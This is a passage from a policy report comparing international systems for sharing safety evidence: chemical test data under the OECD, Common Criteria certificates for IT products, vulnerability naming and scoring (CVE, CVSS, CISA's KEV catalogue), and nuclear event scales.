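### The dispute over bisphenol A

This limitation was central to a dispute over bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of hard plastics and can linings that can act like the hormone oestrogen. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) objected to regulators' use of GLP to decide which studies count. GLP exists for studies that companies submit to regulators, and university scientists seldom work under it, so a preference for GLP tends to favour industry-funded research.

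Favoring studies done under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) could exclude much of the evidence. According to *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure*, the FDA and the European Food Safety Authority said they would consider all available data on bisphenol A (BPA), but their guidelines narrowed the review to a few GLP studies and left out nearly 1,000 others. Two other panels, one from the US National Toxicology Program and one of academic scientists, had essentially the same literature available but came to different conclusions.

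Tyl (2009), who had directed some of the industry-funded studies that the critics attacked, responded in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*. Tyl complained that the critics had ignored the different roles of exploratory research and guideline studies. Exploratory research can discover a possible effect, but before regulators use that effect to judge thousands of chemicals, someone has to show that different laboratories can measure it reliably. Tyl describes how new measurements go through this validation.

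Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, agreed that record-keeping rules help prevent fraud, as they were originally meant to, but objected that regulators had turned these rules into a test of scientific quality. vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, added that more than 200 government-funded animal studies had found effects of BPA at low doses, while no industry-funded study had.

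That contrast is a good reason for suspicion, but the two groups differed in more than funding. Guideline studies look for a fixed list of effects, while academic researchers often look for new ones and may find it easier to publish a positive result. The critics have a stronger case about the selection of evidence. The 1981 decision sets a minimum for what countries must accept. It does not require regulators to ignore studies done outside GLP, but some agencies used it to screen them out.

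The dispute also shows that accepting shared data does not always settle disagreements between countries. European regulators relied on a 2002 study by Tyl and colleagues for the highest dose of BPA at which no harm appeared. According to *Qualichem In Vivo*, three Nordic countries still disagreed with other European countries about whether BPA harms the nervous system, and this led to another study, published in 2009.

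### The slow entry of new methods

A new test is guaranteed acceptance abroad only after the OECD adopts it as a Test Guideline. Until then, companies have a reason to stay with the old test, because those that use the new one risk having to do both. The OECD set up a group on hormone-disrupting chemicals in 1996 and published its first comprehensive guide to identifying them in 2012. In 2017 it adopted the first dedicated guidelines for manufactured nanomaterials, whose tiny particles can behave differently from the same substance in bulk.

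The OECD admits that a checklist of animal tests is unlikely to keep up efficiently with the number of chemicals that laws now require governments to assess. In response, it now amends the guidelines more often, almost every year, and in 2018 its Council gave a technical committee the power to approve amendments. It also promotes methods that predict a chemical's effects from its structure or from tests on similar chemicals. In European registration data for existing substances, such predictions supplied 39 per cent of the newly generated information. Some delay is hard to avoid because 45 countries promise to rely on results from laboratories they do not control.

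### Why countries could agree

National laws had already dealt with the hardest incentive problem, which was getting companies to pay for safety tests. A company that must submit safety data to register a pesticide cannot sell it by leaving the testing to competitors. The countries in MAD still had to agree on test methods and on how to check laboratories. That is much closer to a coordination problem, because each country gains from accepting foreign data if it expects the data to be sound and the others to accept its own.

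Exporters had a strong reason to support common rules, because a new pesticide costs €21.5 million to test and goes on sale in an average of 3.5 regions. Countries could also refuse test data from those that did not inspect their laboratories, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* attributes some of the system's success to peer pressure among OECD members, who meet regularly and review each other's conduct.

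Chemicals are also convenient to test, because a pure sample of a pesticide has the same properties in any country and will still have them in ten years. Laboratories can repeat a standard method, and inspectors can reconstruct a test from its raw data. Governments recognise each other's security certificates for IT products, but these products change with every update. AI models are harder still to test, because a developer can alter a model or its safeguards in a day, and the score depends on how much effort the tester puts into elicitation.

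Joining MAD did not require governments to agree on how much risk is acceptable. A country can accept a foreign study in full and still ban the chemical. This made the agreement easier to sign, and it is also why MAD has harmonised safety evidence far more than regulatory decisions.

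## Security certificates for IT products under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, such as routers, operating systems and passport chips. A laboratory tests a product, a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, and other countries accept the certificate without repeating the tests. Mutual Acceptance of Data works similarly for chemicals, but accepting another country's results is harder for IT products because updates keep changing them, attackers look for whatever the laboratory missed, and governments use them to protect secrets from each other.

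### Profiles, targets and assurance levels

A *protection profile* lists the security requirements for a whole category of products, such as firewalls. A *security target* is the vendor's own document about one product. It specifies the version that the laboratory will examine, the parts of the product to be evaluated, and the vendor's security claims. Patel (2026), drawing on experience as an evaluator at an American laboratory, points out in *SoK* that an evaluation covers nothing outside the security target.

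Seven *evaluation assurance levels*, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how closely the evaluator examines a product and the way its vendor developed it. A product certified at a higher level has been examined more closely, but it doesn't necessarily have more security features.

### A network switch goes through certification

A company that wants to sell a network switch for use in American national security systems needs a certificate. It writes a security target that matches the US protection profile for network devices, requirement by requirement. In it, the company might claim that the switch supports twelve combinations of encryption methods. The company then chooses and pays an accredited laboratory, one that has passed a formal check of its competence.

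An evaluator unpacks the switch and follows the company's instructions to set up the configuration that the certificate will cover. The evaluator offers the switch one combination of encryption methods at a time, and may find that only nine of the twelve the company claims work. Testing of that requirement stops until the company corrects its claim or the product. Much of the other work involves provoking failures. The evaluator enters wrong passwords, presents broken digital credentials, and checks that the switch rejects them for the right reason.

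The laboratory also searches public sources for known flaws that might affect the switch and tries to exploit them. For this kind of product, it has to imitate only a "basic" attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. The laboratory sends a technical report to the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a US National Security Agency programme that reviews the work and issues the certificate. The public can read the security target and a certification report, but not the technical report. According to Patel, evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

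The boundary gives the vendor a lot of control over the result. A security target can leave out the features that customers use most, or assume that another system handles passwords. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of a Windows version with an EAL4 certificate. The evaluation had assumed a well-managed community of non-hostile users, a condition that few networks with an internet connection meet.

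### The recognition arrangement and its 2014 revision

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) spares vendors from repeating certification in every country. It has more than thirty members. Seventeen national schemes were issuing certificates in 2021, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022). Other members only accept certificates. Cyprus joined as one of these in August 2025, according to the CCRA's *News and Events*. Before a country can start issuing certificates, it must pass a "shadow certification", described in the CCRA's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020). Assessors visit the national body and check how it supervises its laboratories.

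Until 2014, members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4, as the testing company atsec (2012) described. The revised arrangement keeps that limit only for products that meet a *collaborative protection profile*, which governments, vendors and laboratories from several countries write together. For all other products, the limit is EAL2. If a French laboratory evaluates a firewall at EAL4 without such a profile, the vendor pays for the additional scrutiny, but Canada now treats the certificate as EAL2 under the rule in the CCRA's *Certified Products*.

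American officials gave their reasons in Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology*. Two laboratories could evaluate the same product and reach very different results, depending on what they decided to measure. NIAP's director, Janine Pedersen, said the assurance levels had led to "a paperwork exercise" more than a test of the product. Critics had made the same complaint in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007). The equipment seller Black Box's *NIAP certification vs EAL certification for security testing* explains that vendors also chose which requirements to claim, so buyers could hardly compare similar products. Pedersen gave no figures for how often laboratories had disagreed, and the officials' account doesn't show whether the different results came from careless laboratories or from vendors making different claims.

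In the vision statement of the CCRA (2012), every member country agreed that common profiles would help to produce "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results", but two objected to the EAL2 limit. atsec argued in *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that products in the same category differ too much for a detailed script to replace an evaluator's judgement, and that some members should have raised the standard of their laboratories instead. atsec sells expert evaluations, so it had an interest in this view, but Patel's account supports part of it. The scripts test each requirement separately, so they can miss a flaw that appears only when two features interact.

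The change did make some evaluations faster. Samsung's Galaxy S4 and S5 phones passed before they went on sale, whereas vendors under the old system had routinely waited years. The United States also still uses foreign evaluations. atsec's *One Year of EUCC* counts more than 238 evaluations that the company completed under the German, Swedish and Italian schemes, and reports that 52 of those products reached NIAP's approved list. The share ranged from 4 of about 122 German evaluations to 15 of about 23 Italian ones. Some vendors may never have sought an American listing, so these figures do not measure how often NIAP rejected foreign evaluations.

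### The European scheme

Some European states had a closer agreement, SOG-IS, which recognised higher levels than the CCRA for chips and smart cards. A recital of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *TITLE III*, calls SOG-IS the most important model for mutual recognition in this field but says it had limited effect because only some member states took part.

The EU replaced its national schemes with a single one, the EUCC, which applies in all 27 member states. Certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025, and the national schemes had to stop issuing new certificates by March 2026. The EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how strong an attacker the evaluation considers. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, laboratories and certification bodies need accreditation for both levels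 and also need authorisation from a national authority for "high". Vendors may still write a security target without a protection profile, which the United States no longer allows.

ENISA's public register, *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, listed 112 certificates in 2026, mostly for chips and smart cards. Worldwide, a 2025 version of the CCRA's *Certified Products List* had 1,794 active products and 4,519 archived ones.

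The EUCC has also created a gap in international recognition by letting private companies issue certificates. For example, atsec's certification arm has approved two of atsec's own laboratories and plans to work with them. Countries outside the EU accept a private body's certificate only if a national authority has overseen that particular certification. ENISA calls this arrangement a short-term solution and says full mutual recognition will take further work.

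Even full recognition of certificates would not settle the most political question, which is whether a government should trust the manufacturer. The EU register includes equipment from Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision, Chinese companies whose products the United States restricts on national security grounds. A laboratory can show that a router meets its stated requirements, but a government can't determine from tests of the current version whether to trust the manufacturer to write the next update.

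### Whether certified products are more secure

In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office criticised NIAP for providing no metrics or evidence that the Common Criteria improve security, as FCW's *GAO* (2006) reported. The best evidence since then comes from Janovsky and colleagues, who collected the records of 5,356 active and archived certificates and matched them by product name and version to the main US database of software vulnerabilities.

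They found at least one known vulnerability in 362 of the certified products, or about 7 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because the method could link only 13 per cent of the certificates to any product in the database. The most common flaws, such as buffer overflows, were also common in open-source software.

About 41 per cent of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Evaluators have to search for known flaws, so they may have missed some of these. But the matching was approximate, and vendors may have fixed some of the flaws or switched off the affected features before the evaluation.

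Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products that underwent more demanding evaluations were more secure. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative number means that products with more demanding evaluations tended to have fewer or less severe flaws.

| Measure of scrutiny | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
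| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Management of product versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |

The level of scrutiny had almost no relationship with the number of flaws. Products that received more scrutiny did tend to have less severe flaws, but the relationship was modest: a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in ranks. Evaluators may be catching the worst flaws, but careful vendors may also be the ones who pay for higher levels, and the kinds of products certified at those levels may have less severe flaws anyway. The study had no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it cannot show that certification improved anything.

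It also left smart cards out of these calculations, because that industry seldom reports flaws to the public database. This is unfortunate because ENISA considers chips and smart cards the area where the Common Criteria have worked best. Smart cards make up 32 per cent of all certificates, according to *Chain of trust* (2024).

In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how some Infineon chips generated encryption keys, which let an attacker work out a secret key from the matching public one. Laboratories had evaluated these chips at high assurance levels, against attackers much stronger than the "basic" kind, but missed the flaw.

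Card makers build certified products on top of certified chips, so one missed flaw can affect many certificates. An Austrian health-care provider's warning went to all EU members in June 2017, but it named two card products, not the chip's maker. Janovsky and colleagues later traced those two products to two chip certificates, and from there to more than a hundred other certificates. Estonia's national identity card used a different chip with the same faulty code, so it was not among them. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before an election in which people could vote online with the card. The countries had recognised each other's certificates for years but had no reliable way to find every product that depended on a bad one.

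Simple attacks can defeat certified products. Patel describes a certified device for entering bank-card PINs that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and inserting a paperclip. Nobody at the laboratory had thought of this attack. Evaluators in any country can repeat a list of prescribed tests, so the results are easy to recognise abroad, but finding a new attack takes skill, curiosity and time. The laboratory's customer pays for that time and usually wants the certificate quickly.

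### What an update does to a certificate

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When the vendor releases a security patch, customers must either install it and run an uncertified version or keep the certified version with a known flaw.

Vendors can extend a certificate to a slightly changed product through a *maintenance update*, without a full evaluation. They explain the change in an impact analysis, which the public cannot read. Larger changes require a new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 maintenance updates for products with known vulnerabilities. One vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public when the certificate was issued. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions so that customers would keep it switched off. Several vendors argued that the flaw lay outside the boundary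 set in the security target.

Certification bodies also limit how long they rely on old evaluations. The United States lists a product for two years, while most other countries allow five. In sec-certs' online database, *Common Criteria*, an American certificate issued on 1 June 2026 for Juniper's EX4400 switch software lasts until June 2028, while an EUCC certificate issued the same day for a French electronic travel document product lasts until 2031. For cards built on certified chips, German and Dutch bodies require a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate in the chain every 18 months. Under the EUCC, vendors must monitor and manage vulnerabilities while a certificate is valid, and the EU amended its rules on updates in December 2025, according to ENISA.

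These rules suit chips, which change slowly, much better than cloud services, whose providers may change the software every day. An evaluation lasting months would then certify a version that nobody uses any more. Patel considers certifying the process that produces each version, or certifying a small, stable core, but finds that neither has a workable form yet.

Machine-learning components make certification harder. An evaluator can check twelve encryption options one by one, but a model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can list all of it in advance. Each retraining also creates a new version. Before recognising each other's certificates for these components, governments would have to agree on what to certify about a model and how much it could change before the certificate became invalid.

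## Names and severity scores for software vulnerabilities

Janovsky and colleagues could check certified products for known vulnerabilities because the computer industry records them under common names. A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. The people who find vulnerabilities, the vendors that fix them and the organisations that install the fixes mostly don't deal with each other directly, so they rely on a shared naming system, a severity score, a US government database and a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are already using.

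Two US agencies do much of the work of naming software vulnerabilities and scoring their severity. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian government networks, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

| Tool | Who runs it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| CVE identifier | The MITRE Corporation, with CISA's funding | One name for each flaw |
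| CVSS score | FIRST, an association of security response teams | A severity score from 0 to 10 |
| National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | NIST | Affected products, type of flaw and other details |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue | CISA | Evidence that attackers are using the flaw |

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and an identifier such as CVE-2017-0144 consists of a year and a serial number. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software vendors, assign the identifiers. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies each new record within about an hour, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). NIST's analysts then add details that security tools can read automatically, which they call enrichment.

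### From a private report to a patch

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a company's file-sharing server. Anyone can upload a file with commands hidden in its name, and the server runs them when an administrator opens the list of new files. If the researcher published the flaw immediately, attackers would learn of it before customers had a defence. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the researcher tells the vendor privately, and they agree on a date to publish the flaw and the patch together.

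Meanwhile the vendor, or another numbering authority, reserves a CVE identifier so that the researcher, the vendor and any other company using the same code know they are discussing the same flaw. On the agreed day the vendor releases the patch and an advisory, and the CVE record becomes public. For critical flaws, the average time from reserving an identifier to publication had fallen to about 33 days in 2024, according to *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026).

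These steps sometimes happen out of order. Google disclosed a flaw in its Chrome browser on 28 October 2021 under the reserved identifier CVE-2021-38000, but the official record did not appear until 23 November. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) notes that CISA had put the flaw on its list by then. The reserved identifier was enough for CISA to tell government agencies which flaw to fix.

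After publication, thousands of organisations have to find out whether they run the vulnerable software. A scanner's report, the vendor's advisory and CISA's list may describe the flaw in different words, but a computer can match them by the CVE identifier. *KEVGraph* (2026) describes a tool that does this for flaws listed on the code-sharing site GitHub, which assigns its own advisory numbers. The OSV database records the matching CVE identifiers as aliases. The tool looks up each software package that a program uses in OSV and checks the aliases against CISA's list, so nobody has to compare the descriptions by hand.

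Rival companies can easily adopt the same names for software flaws because using a CVE identifier doesn't commit anyone to an opinion about how dangerous the flaw is, which is harder to agree on. Each company gains more from using the names as others do the same.

### One disputed input

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns eight judgements about a flaw into a number. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or more are rated critical. Suppose two analysts use version 3.1 to score the file-sharing flaw. They agree that an attacker can exploit it over the internet, without an account or special conditions, and can then read, change or delete everything on the server. They also agree that the damage stops at that server.

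The two analysts disagree about "user interaction", that is, whether anyone besides the attacker has to take part. One answers yes, because an administrator must open the page. The other answers no, because administrators open it every day and the attacker only has to wait.

When the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the formula in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* adds an impact score to an exploitability score, caps the total at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. Each judgement has a fixed weight. Severe harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability has a weight of 0.56 each, so

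impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87.

The weights for network access, low complexity and no account are 0.85, 0.77 and 0.85. If *U* is the weight for user interaction,

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *U*.

| User interaction | *U* | Exploitability | Sum with impact | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 3.89 | 9.76 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Required | 0.62 | 2.84 | 8.71 | 8.8 | High |

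If a company's policy is to patch critical flaws within a week and high-severity ones within a month, this one answer delays the patch by about three weeks.

The score is less of a measurement than its decimal places suggest. NIST (2022) explains that nobody had data on the true severity of flaws to derive the scoring equations from, so specialists at FIRST maintain the equations using expert opinion.

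### How often scorers disagree

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score four weaknesses each. One was a "stored cross-site scripting" flaw, in which an attacker plants malicious code on a website and the code runs when somebody visits the page. As in the file-sharing example, scorers had to decide whether the attack required user interaction. Of the 97 people who scored this flaw, 58 per cent said it did and 42 per cent said it did not. FIRST's published examples list it as "required", but about 30 per cent of all participants had never consulted the CVSS documentation.

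Nine months later, 59 of the participants each scored two of the same weaknesses again, and 68 per cent of them changed the severity rating of at least one. Overall, 51 of the 118 ratings (43 per cent) changed. Half of the retested weaknesses were missing precautions that arguably don't count as vulnerabilities, but the ratings of the two ordinary flaws changed almost as often, in 25 of 59 cases.

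People with more years of CVSS experience did not score more accurately, but those who used the official documents while scoring did. Wunder and colleagues chose types of flaw and questions that experts had called troublesome, so their results probably exaggerate disagreement about ordinary flaws. Participants also scored alone, whereas 55 per cent said colleagues always or often reviewed their scores at work.

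The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General avoided the selection problem by drawing flaws at random. Two of its cybersecurity specialists independently scored 69 flaws, and their answers to all eight questions matched for only eight flaws, or 12 per cent. This test is strict because one different answer counts as a mismatch, even if the final rating is the same. If agreement were equally likely on every question and independent between questions, a rate of about 76 per cent per question would produce this result. NIST replied that its own analysts receive months of training and that it double-checks all their scores.

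Most of the people Wunder et al. surveyed knew that scores differed between raters, yet about three quarters still found CVSS useful. A security team can use it to explain to a customer in one word why a flaw needs attention, and colleagues can use its eight questions to see where they disagree.

### Severity and actual attacks

CVSS measures how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it. FIRST warns users not to treat the score as a measure of risk, but 59 per cent of respondents in the survey by Wunder and colleagues said they used CVSS to decide what to fix first.

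Attackers use few of the known flaws. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 order that created the list of exploited flaws, cites a study that put the share below 4 per cent. Severity partly predicts which flaws they will choose. In data from the security company Bitsight, Edwards found that nearly 60 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list had a critical rating, compared with 30 per cent of other flaws.

If these percentages hold generally and attackers exploit 4 per cent of all flaws, they exploit about 8 per cent of critical flaws and 2 per cent of the rest. Critical flaws are then more than three times as likely to be attacked, but a team that patched only those would spend more than nine tenths of its effort on flaws that nobody attacks and would miss two in five of the flaws that attackers exploit. The calculation is rough because Edwards could study only flaws that Bitsight can detect from the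 internet, about a fifth of the list at the time.

More recent figures show a similar mismatch. In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Hinton (2026) reports that Microsoft's security release for October 2026 covered 1,415 flaws. 85 of them were rated critical, and attackers had exploited one of the 1,415, though they may exploit others later.

### A shared list and an order to act

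Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley explain in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that CISA launched the KEV catalogue in November 2021 because organisations had too many flaws to choose from, with more than 25,000 new ones in 2022 alone. To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE identifier, evidence that attackers have used it or tried to, and an available remedy. Anyone can read the list, but CISA's order required only federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws by a deadline, most often three weeks. Comparing those agencies with other organisations could help separate the effect of the order from that of the list.

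Edwards found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws and 621 days to fix an unlisted one, but much of this gap reflects the kinds of flaws on the list. Organisations fixed listed flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones among those rated critical and 1.8 times as fast among those rated high, but there was almost no difference among those of medium severity. Exploited flaws also attract news coverage and vendor warnings, which would speed up patching even if CISA published nothing. A study that followed the same flaws just before and after listing would be more convincing evidence of the list's effect.

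CISA's own estimate is much smaller. According to SecurityWeek, CISA found that federal agencies and other organisations enrolled in its services fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones. It also reported that the number of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 per cent at federal agencies, which the order covered, and by 31 per cent at local governments and critical infrastructure operators outside the order. If the two groups would otherwise have improved equally, the order accounts for 41 percentage points of the federal decline. But the federal agencies may have started with more neglected flaws, and some of the 31 per cent may be a general improvement unrelated to the list.

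Edwards compared how federal agencies and other organisations dealt with the same flaws and deadlines. Agencies fixed 63 per cent more listed flaws on time than other organisations, an absolute difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met the deadline in 53.6 per cent of cases and other organisations in 34.2 per cent. Both groups could see the list, so the order to agencies is a plausible cause of the gap, though agencies may also differ in staff and budgets. Even under the order, agencies missed the deadline for nearly half of these critical flaws.

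The order carried no penalties for lateness, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress. CISA could also see unpatched flaws at 102 agencies in real time, according to congressional testimony reported by The Record. The improvement may therefore come from supervision as much as from the deadlines.

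An earlier order, from 2015, used scans instead of a public list. The Department of Homeland Security scanned agencies' internet-facing systems and gave them 30 days to fix any critical flaw it found. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws on time over four years, or 69 per cent. There was no comparison group, but the department checked the fixes itself rather than relying on the agencies' reports.

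In June 2026 CISA replaced the 2021 order, along with a 2019 order on internet-facing systems. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets deadlines based on four questions: whether the vulnerable system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attacker gains partial or total control. CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE identifier, so each agency only has to work out which of its systems are exposed. For the most dangerous combinations, agencies must fix the flaw within three days and check for intruders, while some low-risk flaws can wait for the next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

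The new deadline is shorter because attackers act quickly. In the study behind the 2021 order, attackers had used half of the exploited flaws within two days of disclosure, well before a three-week deadline. The new order also affects private companies, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will make matching rules mandatory for suppliers on 7 December 2026.

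### Everyone uses it, one government pays

Besides the coordination problem of choosing a common name, there is a free-rider problem in funding the system that supplies it. The US government pays for CVE records and the NVD, and companies and governments around the world use both for free.

In 2023 CISA supplied nearly $3.8 million for the NVD, about half its funding, but did not renew it. The contract for NIST's analysts lapsed in February 2024 and enrichment almost stopped. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, NIST had known since July 2022 that it would need a new contractor. NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, which required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but it has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

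CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024, using the same contractor, but the two agencies did not coordinate. The inspectors found at least 21,000 cases in which both had done the same task for the same flaw. After December 2024 CISA stopped recording which product versions a flaw affects because this took too long, which left the NVD as the only federal source of that information. Without it, a company's software can't automatically match a new flaw to the products the company runs.

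In April, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record (NIST, 2026). It now prioritises categories such as flaws in critical software, no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one, and has marked the old backlog "Not Scheduled". NIST says the backlog contains no flaws from CISA's list because it has always prioritised those. But the inspectors found that NIST had taken longer than one working day to enrich 34 per cent of the flaws on that list. Such delays matter more now that some deadlines are only three days.

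The naming system was also at risk in April 2025, when MITRE warned that its government contract to run the CVE Program would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment. Some Europeans were already building alternatives. ENISA opened a European vulnerability database in May 2025, and Luxembourg's national computer emergency centre, CIRCL, runs GCVE, which lets participating organisations issue their own identifiers without depending on a central body.

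These alternatives reduce dependence on the US government, but they could give the same flaw several names. As in the OSV database, that does little harm if someone keeps the aliases accurate. Otherwise, defenders will have to compare descriptions by hand again.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

By 13 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE records for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In May, the Commerce Department's inspectors had projected a total of just over 60,000. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI. The best-known such effort, Anthropic's Glasswing programme, accounted for only 442 of the records.

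Estimates of how much attacks have increased differ. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit a steady 1.4 per cent or so of flaws, so the number exploited has roughly doubled along with the total. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security unit of the equipment maker Cisco, found that additions to CISA's list rose by 37 per cent while published flaws rose by 105 per cent. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's percentage would imply about 1,400 exploited flaws by mid-November, ten times Google's figure to the end of August.

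The industry has no common rule for when to call a flaw "exploited", even though each flaw has a common name. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, met this problem at CIRCL when they combined several public lists. One source had recorded the publication of attack code as an attack, which affected 40 per cent of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. They could correct the error because they had recorded where each date came from.

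Repairs are not keeping up with discoveries. In November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI discoveries, and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers. Some of those maintainers may have had only weeks to respond. A patch also does nothing until users install it, and installation was slow long before the surge. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* found that faster disclosure had not led to faster repair, and put the median time to remedy a critical flaw at 1,668 days, or more than four and a half years. This is far longer than Edwards's figures, so the two studies probably measured different things, but both describe delays much longer than attackers need.

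AI also makes coordinated disclosure riskier. If many people can search the same code with similar tools, an attacker is more likely to find a reported flaw while the vendor is still preparing the patch. Once the patch is published, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what the vendor changed. Google's researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI for this. Organisations then have to install the patch before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw.

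Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Google expects AI-assisted discovery and exploitation to keep growing in the short to medium term. Both forecasts could be right, since old flaws can take years to find and fix.

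## Alarm scales and notification duties for nuclear accidents and epidemics

Governments rate the severity of nuclear accidents much as the computer industry scores software flaws, but they base the ratings mainly on what has already happened and use them to inform the public. A separate treaty requires governments to warn other countries. In public health, one set of rules covers both the warning and the decision to declare an international emergency.

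### Seven levels of nuclear event

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. Its designers wanted each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Events without safety significance get Level 0. The names, boundaries and examples below come from the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.

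| Level | Name | Release to the air (terabecquerels of iodine-131 or equivalent) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Above about 50,000 | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | 5,000 to 50,000 | Explosion in a tank of highly radioactive waste |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | 500 to 5,000 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to 500 | One death from radiation |
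| 3 | Serious incident | – | Radiation burns to a worker's hand |
| 2 | Incident | – | A radiotherapy beam hits an electrician above the ceiling |
| 1 | Anomaly | – | One person's dose exceeds the annual legal limit |

Officials judge each event by three criteria and use the highest resulting level. The criteria are harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that hold radioactive material inside a plant, and failures of "defence in depth", the layers of precautions that prevent accidents. A reactor core meltdown that releases little radiation still gets a high rating under the second criterion. The third covers near misses, which can reach Level 3 at most.

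For large accidents, the first criterion uses the amount of material released, because a successful evacuation would keep people's doses low and make the accident look minor. Officials convert each radioactive substance into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. In one of the manual's examples, a reactor fire releases 500 to 700 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 terabecquerels of caesium-137. The conversion factor for caesium-137 is 40, so the total is between 1,300 terabecquerels (500 + 20 × 40) and 2,300 terabecquerels (700 + 40 × 40), which makes the accident Level 5.

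The country where an event happens rates it through a designated national officer. Almost 80 countries have one, according to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. They share ratings of Level 2 and above on a common website, within 24 hours if possible, but participation is voluntary. Officers in other countries can ask about the reasoning behind a rating. The scale has no outside check comparable to nuclear operators' reviews of each other's plants.

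### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

The legal duty to warn other countries is older than the scale. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening.

Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident releases radioactive material that may cross a border and endanger people in another country, the state responsible must immediately tell the countries at risk and the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and send further information as it becomes available. The duty does not depend on an INES rating, so a government need not determine how severe an accident is before warning its neighbours.

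Governments face no fine under the convention for failing to report an accident, but other countries can measure radiation in their own air, so a government is unlikely to hide a large release for long.

### Fukushima's rating came after the evacuations

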